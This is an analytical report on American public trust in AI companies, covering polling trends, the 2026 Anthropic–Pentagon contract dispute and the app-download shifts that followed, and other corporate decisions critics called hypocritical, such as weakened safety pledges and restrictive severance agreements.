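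When Navigator Research let respondents choose up to three organisations they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose experts outside both government and the AI industry, 33% chose a new federal agency and 21% chose AI companies. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. A rule that gives outside experts a large role could therefore remain popular even if a scandal made people think less of both the companies and the government.

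### What has changed over time

If scandals at AI companies increase demand for regulation, distrust and demand should rise together. Several pollsters, including Gallup and Quinnipiac, have repeated their questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey with Bentley University. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an earlier survey of 1,397 adults, published in March.

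| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| At least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
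| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |

Demand for regulation has grown, but distrust of companies has changed much less. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose more than either, which again suggests that worry about the technology is the stronger influence. The comparison is rough because the dates differ and Gallup's question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and supermarkets. Gallup's figure of 27% is also still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

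Pew's overall figure stayed at 59% while Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Opposite reactions to a scandal, such as Ruth's and her brother's, could cancel out in the same way.

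The trend is not entirely against AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. In the October survey, 57% of people who said they love the technology wanted more regulation, so support for rules does not seem to require hostility to AI.

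All of these polls are American, and Americans may be unusually anxious about AI. In June 2025, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. If support for rules depends mainly on worry, it may be weaker in those countries, and discrediting a company's warnings might matter more there because people have fewer fears of their own.

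### Whether people can tell the companies apart

A safety-branded company can only disappoint people who know its brand. In Verasight's survey, 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 83% of Google's Gemini, but only 51% had heard of Claude, even though the list gave Anthropic's name beside it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6% of adults used Claude in February, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

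Name recognition is also a poor measure of what people know about a company. Verasight asked respondents whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. In response, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

Open-ended answers give a better idea of what people know, because respondents cannot pick a plausible opinion from a list. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), by the polling firm Slingshot Strategies, describes a survey in which 1,087 US adults spoke their answers into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April. Slingshot named six AI companies and asked whether respondents had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough about the companies to tell them apart. Those with opinions talked about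 ethics, privacy, surveillance and whether a company put profit before the public good. Several praised Anthropic for its position on military use, which was then in the news because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

Reputation rankings suggest much sharper distinctions. In the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the most visible brands in America, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic's score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's differed by 12. So the two best-known safety-branded companies have different reputations, and whatever has hurt OpenAI has not hurt Anthropic equally. Anthropic may even have gained from the comparison (a contrast effect), but a ranking cannot show that.

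The ranking is hard to reconcile with a survey of young Americans that CNBC and Generation Lab published in August 2026. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three quarters of 18- to 34-year-olds did not trust Dario Amodei, whose company has the best reputation for caution, to act responsibly with AI. A smaller share, about 70%, distrusted Sam Altman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

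This may be partly because many of these people did not know who Amodei was. Only 59% of adults under 30 in Verasight's June survey had heard of Claude, so some of the distrust probably came from people with no particular opinion of Anthropic. Many people would reasonably say they do not trust a stranger who runs an AI company. Young adults are also more hostile to AI than older adults on several measures, and a company can be more popular than its chief executive. The distrust figure is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's conduct has disappointed young adults.

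A minority of the public seem to distinguish between AI companies, while the majority mostly don't. An accusation of hypocrisy against Anthropic can disappoint the minority, who knew what it had promised. Everyone else would first hear of the promise when they heard it had been broken. For them the story is another bad report about an AI company, and it could easily count against the whole industry because they mostly don't tell the companies apart.

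### The missing question about alignment research

A limited search found no poll on whether people trust alignment research or the people who do it. One of the closest results is in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), where 52.1% of Americans supported industry funding for AI research. This result covers all AI research, most of which is unrelated to alignment, and people may support company funding without believing the company's findings.

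People in Anthropic's poll trusted independent experts far more than AI companies. An alignment researcher at Anthropic is an expert but not an independent one, and nobody knows whether the public would treat her more like a university scientist or a company spokesman. A pollster could find out by describing the same safety study to everyone, telling half of them that a university produced it and the other half that an AI company did. Repeating the poll after a scandal would show whether the company's researchers had lost credibility and whether university researchers had too.

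No polling yet shows whether corporate hypocrisy has damaged public trust in alignment research.

### Why trust is low

Hypocrisy is only one possible reason for distrusting AI companies, and commentators usually emphasise others. In August 2026 they were debating whether the companies themselves had frightened people. Gioino (2026) argued in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* that a company which constantly talks about safety makes people think of danger. Airlines learned long ago to keep safety out of their advertising, because passengers who read that a flight is safe start to imagine a crash. Gioino's AI example is an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted.

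Amodei had rejected this kind of explanation a few days earlier. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, he agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In his view, ordinary people have for decades suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of exploiting them, and AI is only the latest case. He thought the most accurate criticism was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

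There is some evidence for Amodei's explanation, though he has an obvious interest in it because it excuses his own warnings. In the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues, trust in the AI industry and trust in government correlated at 0.68, which is high for survey answers. People seem to trust or distrust institutions in general and apply that attitude to AI companies. AI companies also look fairly ordinary among unpopular industries. When Verasight asked whether various industries do more good or more harm, 27% answered more good for AI companies and 37% more harm. Social media companies did much worse, at 16% and 51%, and oil and gas companies slightly worse, at 25% and 40%.

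Decades-old distrust cannot explain sudden changes, however. Gallup found that among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in a single year, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Two trends in one age group do not prove a connection, but it makes sense that people starting their careers would resent companies that seem about to make those careers impossible. Job loss was also the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, well ahead of criminal use or AI "going rogue".

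AI executives have warned about jobs too, so this does not quite settle the dispute in Amodei's favour. Axios lists their job-loss predictions among the causes of public apprehension. Slingshot told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition. Gioino may therefore be right that the companies' warnings have hurt them, even if the damaging warnings are about unemployment rather than catastrophe. Nobody has yet tested this by randomly assigning people to see a company's warning and then measuring their trust in the company.

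Partisanship partly explains who distrusts AI companies, but not why so many people do. When Donald Trump returned to the White House and embraced the AI industry, Republicans became more trusting of the companies and Democrats less so. The gap between the parties in OpenAI's reputation score grew from one point in 2024 to 12 points. Yet majorities of both parties had little or no confidence in AI companies in Pew's survey. Gallup even found that Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, despite Trump's support for the industry. The parties differ less over rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans preferred government-led standards.

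Hypocrisy could be part of several of these explanations. A worker who fears for her job may be angrier if the company that threatens it talks about benefiting humanity, and long experience of insincere companies is part of what Amodei means by a crisis of trust. But pollsters have mostly asked whether people trust AI companies, and seldom why. The most direct evidence comes from Slingshot's question about Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. Respondents heard his statement that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads and then said whether they trusted him to manage the risk. A majority did not, and several objected, unprompted, that he was building what he warned against.

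## The Pentagon dispute of early 2026 and how the public reacted

In late February 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon and lost its contract, and OpenAI signed one within hours. The response is the best-measured public reaction to an AI company's stated principles, because analysts were already tracking both companies' apps and pollsters surveyed Americans before and after the dispute.

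### The demand and the refusal

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a court opinion.

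Amodei refused on 26 February. He explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not rule out mass surveillance. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was more limited. He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence, but he considered today's models too unreliable to control them.

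Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", as O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). He also said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could veto its decisions.

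On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Earlier that day, Sam Altman had told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and suggested that OpenAI shared its red lines. Hours after the penalties, he announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

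The legal dispute continues. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in late November Morse expected the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon said in September that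 it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept, even though OpenAI's list looks stricter than Anthropic's two red lines. The contract's limits also depend heavily on existing law. For example, it stops the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

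OpenAI argued that its arrangement was nevertheless safer than Anthropic's. It said the models would run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need AI on the device. OpenAI would also keep control of its safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. Its contract referred to surveillance and weapons laws as they stood, so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. OpenAI said it signed because the military needs good AI and because a deal might calm the conflict between the government and AI companies. It opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same terms.

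The Intercept (2026) objected that the public could not check any of this. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The ban covers the practice Amodei had described. The Pentagon also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

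The charge of hypocrisy mostly concerned motive. Altman had publicly supported a competitor's principles and then taken over its work. OpenAI had published only excerpts from its contract, so ChatGPT users could not have determined whether its protections were weaker than those Anthropic wanted.

### What happened to the apps

The most widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% between Friday 27 February and Saturday 28 February. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose 775% that Saturday, then doubled on Sunday. Claude rose from 124th in Apple's US App Store a month earlier to first on Saturday, pushing ChatGPT into second.

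Lee's other US figures show the two apps moving in opposite directions from 28 February:

| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Much of the fall in ChatGPT's daily users was probably the usual weekend lull, since by Sunday the number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

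Other companies' estimates differ considerably. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose almost 4% on 1 March, to about 312,000, according to Digiday's *In graphic detail*, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell 5%. AI News Hub's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention* (2026) reports that Appfigures estimated only 124,000 US downloads of ChatGPT and 149,000 of Claude on 2 March. All three companies agree that Claude's downloads rose sharply, but it is less certain that ChatGPT's fell.

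### How many users a 295% rise could mean

If 1,000 Americans deleted ChatGPT on the Friday, a 295% rise would mean that 3,950 deleted it on Saturday. The share of users lost depends on how many people normally delete the app and how many have it, so the percentage rise alone doesn't show that ChatGPT lost a large share of its users.

Lee also reports that from 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged 200% above their level in the previous 30 days, or three times the usual number. If the usual number was 1,000, the extra uninstalls over those four days come to

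4 × 2,000 = 8,000.

If the app had 50 million American users, 8,000 extra uninstalls would be 0.016% of them. If the usual number of uninstalls was 100,000 a day instead, the extra uninstalls would be 800,000, or 1.6%. These base numbers are invented because Lee gives only percentages, so the 295% rise could mean a trivial loss of users or a noticeable one.

Uninstalls are also an imperfect measure of lost customers, because someone can delete the app and keep using the website, or cancel a paid subscription and keep the free app.

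### QuitGPT's membership

The QuitGPT campaign, which urges people to abandon ChatGPT, began before the Pentagon dispute. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, many organisers were angry about political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others were angry that the US immigration agency used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. The campaign then reported 17,000 signed pledges.

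The campaign's later totals are much larger and count more than pledges. On 2 March it claimed that over 1.5 million people had taken action, which could mean cancelling a subscription or just sharing a boycott message (Farrant, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, 2026). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* soon reported a claim of 2.5 million, and Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* later reported one of four million. The campaign says it bases the total on website signatures, social media shares and app usage data. The total could therefore count someone who signed, shared and cancelled three times, and could include people who had never used ChatGPT.

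Even if the figure of 2.5 million people is accurate, it would be about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The organisers also told psstpsst, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that uninstalls rose almost 600% after the deal, about twice Sensor Tower's one-day figure. QuitGPT's numbers show that the boycott got a lot of attention, but they don't measure how many customers OpenAI lost.

### How long the shift lasted

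ChatGPT was back in first place in the App Store by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs OpenAI App Store War* (2026). But the chart mainly reflects new downloads, so it says little about whether the people who had tried Claude kept using it. Apptopia, another analytics company, estimates each app's share of daily US users among seven chatbots. These figures come from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief, from the following month's edition and from Digiday:

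| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Claude | 1.5% | 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

Claude kept its new users and continued to gain more. The backlash is much harder to see in ChatGPT's share, which had been falling since the autumn. It fell by about three percentage points in February, almost all of it before the deal, and by about three more in March. People who left over the Pentagon contract may have added only slightly to that decline.

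Uninstalls of ChatGPT stayed high for longer than a weekend. Sensor Tower's estimates, as given in Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026), were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. But ChatGPT also had many more users to lose. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Growth Slows as Uninstalls Surge, Raising Pressure on OpenAI* puts the growth in its monthly users at 168% in January and 78% in April. If those figures are also year on year, uninstalls per user in April were about

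2.32 ÷ 1.78 = 1.3

times their level a year before. In March they were somewhere between two and three times that level. Most of the extra uninstalling had therefore stopped within about two months.

Claude's worldwide downloads peaked at about 20 million in April and slipped to 18 million in May, according to *Claude's App Revenue Is Up 2,500%* (Nelson, 2026). By then the dispute was no longer fresh news, so something else must have been attracting users too.

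### Polls on the dispute

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), commissioned by the technology policy think tank ITIF, polled 1,976 US adults on 25 February, the day before Amodei's refusal. A majority (53%) said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Anthropic's position was popular before most people knew Anthropic held it, so the company's later gains don't show that the public would reward a company for keeping an unpopular principle.

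Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters between 8 and 12 March, after OpenAI's deal. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports that 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth and 21% were not sure. The parties were far apart:

| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

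Two weeks earlier, 43% of Republicans in Morning Consult's poll had said companies should be allowed to restrict their technology. The drop to 14% is too large to be chance, but the questions differed. Change Research named Hegseth and described his position, which encouraged people to answer as party supporters. Trump had also called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" between the two polls. Many Republicans may support company limits in general but dislike Anthropic or its dispute with Trump.

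A third survey seems to contradict the other two. In March the communications agency Team Lewis asked 1,000 Americans about the supply chain label, and Robbins (2026) reports that 48% approved of it, 24% disapproved and 28% were unsure. In Morning Consult's poll, by contrast, 47% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and only 29% thought it necessary. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so neither result is a firm measure of support for the punishment. Team Lewis also found that 61% of its sample wanted private AI companies to have a major or limited say in decisions about military AI. Some respondents may have approved of the label because they assumed that the government had found a real security problem. Others may have approved because they did not want the military to use AI at all, which is closer to Anthropic's concern than to Hegseth's.

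Digiday reports data from Pulsar, which tracks online conversation and scored how positive the talk about each company was, out of 100, before and after the deal. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. The gap widened by 8.9 points, and about 70% of that came from OpenAI's fall (6.2 ÷ 8.9). People who post about AI companies are not typical of the public, but among them OpenAI seems to have lost more goodwill than Anthropic gained.

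### Why Anthropic gained and OpenAI lost

These results fit the experiments on hypocrisy fairly well. Anthropic kept to the red line it had announced, even though it lost a contract and put its partnerships with other military suppliers at risk by doing so. Altman had received credit for standing by Anthropic, then appeared to profit from its punishment. Jordan and colleagues' false-signalling theory predicts resentment in that situation. The resentment would probably have been milder if OpenAI had signed the same contract without first praising Anthropic's stand, or if Anthropic had not just set an example that made OpenAI look worse.

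Some of the credit Anthropic received rested on a misunderstanding. Lee writes that the company chose to "decline a partnership with the Pentagon", but Anthropic had been working with the military for months and wanted to continue. In his statement, Amodei boasted that it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks and listed operational planning among Claude's military uses. In June he said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude was used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, and that such use would not have crossed its red lines. Someone who switched to Claude to avoid military AI could feel deceived on learning this, although Anthropic had described its position openly. Few users seem to have minded that Anthropic weakened its safety framework in the same week as Amodei's statement.

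Some critics thought Anthropic was partly to blame for the dispute. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that Amodei "caused this mess". In her view, years of exaggerated claims about AI had persuaded the military to use unreliable models for dangerous work, and Anthropic was now warning about a problem it had helped create.

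Other things besides principle helped Claude. Trump's attack on Anthropic gave people who dislike him a reason to download its app, whatever they thought about autonomous weapons. It also brought enormous free publicity to a product many Americans had never heard of. Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials in February that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that Claude ranked 42nd before the commercials and stayed in the top ten afterwards. TBPN Digest credits the commercials only with a rise from about 26th to 18th, and attributes the bigger jump to the dispute. Apptopia's figures show Claude's share more than doubling in February, but the dispute became a public confrontation only in the last week of that month, so advertising or the product itself probably contributed a good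 deal.

Switching was also unusually easy. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an appeal to potential boycotters, according to which changing chatbots takes ten seconds and costs essentially nothing. Claude had recently added a feature for importing a user's saved information from another chatbot. A mild preference could therefore be enough to make someone switch. A hospital or bank that has built its software around OpenAI's models would find leaving much harder.

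The app data suggest a contrast effect, with no sign of people giving up on AI. Apptopia estimates that daily chatbot users grew by 5% from February to March. Lee found that US downloads of Google's Gemini rose 9% on average over the two days when Claude's jumped, although Google also had a contract to supply AI to the military. But these figures only cover what people used, and somebody can use Claude every day while trusting the whole industry less.

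A limited search found nothing that measured a change in support for AI safety. Each of the three polls questioned people only once, and none asked about compulsory testing or trust in alignment research. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are only part of what safety rules would cover, and a voter can want limits on both without worrying that AI might escape human control. Quinnipiac repeated its question about regulation in March 2026 and found a five-point rise in demand for it, but the previous poll was eleven months earlier, and many events in between could explain the rise.

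In written comments that Change Research collected, many voters who chose neither the company nor the military as the right decision-maker called for Congress to step in. One independent wanted a law on when and how the government can use AI companies' technology. Under such a law, the limits would no longer depend on Amodei's conscience or the terms of Altman's contract.

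## Other commercial choices that drew charges of hypocrisy

During the Pentagon dispute, people showed what they thought by downloading and deleting apps. There is no similar evidence for most other choices that critics have called hypocritical. Reports on them usually cover what the company had said, what it did, how it explained the choice and who complained, but give no figures for public opinion.

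| Choice | What the company had said | What it did | Its reason | Main objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework, 2026 | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Dropped the commitment | Pausing alone could leave careless developers in front | Close observers of AI safety |
| Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | It would not build AI for weapons | Removed the pledge | Democracies should lead in AI | Journalists, human rights groups |
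| Anthropic and Gulf money, 2025 | Democracies should set the terms for powerful AI | Sought investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar | It needed capital to keep up | Journalists |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–25 | Its research would be free of the need to make money | Removed the limit on investors' profits | It needed far more capital | Former staff, Elon Musk |
| OpenAI's exit agreements, until 2024 | Its primary duty was to humanity | Threatened the shares of leavers who would not promise silence | Altman said he had not known | Former staff, journalists, senators |
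| Anthropic's severance agreements, until 2024 | It put safety first | Stopped some leavers from criticising it | The terms were standard | Members of an online forum |
| Anthropic's lobbying on state laws, 2025 | AI is dangerous enough to need rules | Supported state rules | Congress had not acted | David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser |
| Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Congress should pass a rigorous law | Circulated a draft weaker than the main bill | It was an early version of published proposals | Safety advocates |

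### Weakened promises

Anthropic originally wrote that its framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). The February 2026 version has no such requirement.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said it had expected dangerous capabilities to be easier to recognise. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act as well. But its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to put in place some of the protections planned for later models. The research organisation RAND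 had judged that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic was blunter in its statement to Business Insider, citing "heightened competition", according to Firstpost.

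In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now separately lists what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public safety goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, though the models of February 2026 did not yet require it. Because the goals are explicitly nonbinding, missing one would not really break a commitment, which makes future charges of hypocrisy harder to prove.

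Anthropic says it acted before reaching the levels at which the old rules became impractical, and so before the promise had restricted it much. But the ambiguous biology tests suggest that it was already near a difficult decision. Within about two months it also announced Mythos, a model with cyberattack abilities so strong that Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a change in the American policy debate to its release. This gives critics a reason to doubt that the timing was innocent, though it doesn't show that the old framework would have required a pause.

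According to thezvi, many people who follow AI safety closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. They also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This is spillover within a small, well-informed group, and it undermines a main purpose of the original framework, which was to encourage competitors to copy it.

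Google's weapons pledge is a useful comparison because Google has never relied as heavily as Anthropic on a reputation for caution. It made the pledge in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Weapons appeared under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", according to The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025, it replaced both limits with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law, as The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) reports.

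Two senior Google executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said that the technology had evolved and that democracies should lead its development. A writer at Fortune (2025) was unimpressed and recalled that the company had already abandoned its motto, "Don't be evil".

Anthropic and Google both replaced a limit that outsiders could check with a process that the company largely runs itself, and both blamed competition. That explanation may well be true, but almost any company could give it at almost any time. A promise like this is only useful if the company keeps it even when its competitors behave worse.

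### Money and ownership

Dario Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them. In July 2025 *WIRED* obtained a message in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". The American Bazaar reports that Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round in September 2025.

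*WIRED* also reported that Amodei expected outsiders to call this hypocritical. He answered that a company can consistently want nobody to do something and still do it reluctantly once everyone else does. This argument is sound up to a point. Someone can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money, and a climate scientist can fly to a conference and still support a tax on flights. But the argument is most convincing from a company that has visibly tried to get the ban it says it wanted. It could also justify taking money from almost any investor, since nearly any investor could help a company stay at the frontier.

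In the message, Amodei made the kind of admission that led people to forgive honest hypocrites in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues. However, he made it to his employees, and everyone else learned of it from a leak. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the message with Anthropic's founding commitment to develop AI ethically.

OpenAI, which needed money even earlier, created a for-profit arm in 2019 under the control of the original non-profit. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with any further profit going to the non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, and the non-profit would have lost control. OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary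 shares without a limit on profits.

Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, had already sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its mission. In April 2025 former employees and other critics, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They argued that the non-profit existed to protect the public and could not do so after giving up control. The following month, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The restructuring went ahead on those terms in October 2025 and removed the limit on returns.

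OpenAI's critics therefore won a partial concession, unlike critics of Anthropic's framework. This is probably because OpenAI was a charity, and attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, whereas no official was responsible for holding Anthropic to its voluntary promise to pause.

### Agreements that kept staff quiet

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from disclosing that it existed. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

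Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. *Vox* then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promise.

Anthropic's case was milder. In July 2024 a member of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, said Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that signers could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, confirmed that such terms had been standard in severance agreements and some foreign contracts. He wrote that they conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was already removing them, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

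These agreements affected few people, but they matter for trust in alignment research. The public cannot inspect the models, so it depends on employees to report when a company's safety claims are false. If a company can pay employees to stay silent, the public can no longer take reassurance from a lack of complaints.

They also seem to have influenced legislation. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, citing restrictive severance agreements as a reason. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law that September, prohibits large developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Legislators had other reasons to protect whistleblowers, but a rule was aimed at the same conduct that had already caused a scandal at one company.

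### Accusations that Anthropic wants too much regulation, or too little

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets government rules to serve it instead of the public. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" that people must acknowledge before they can tame it, according to 404 Media. Sacks added that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups.

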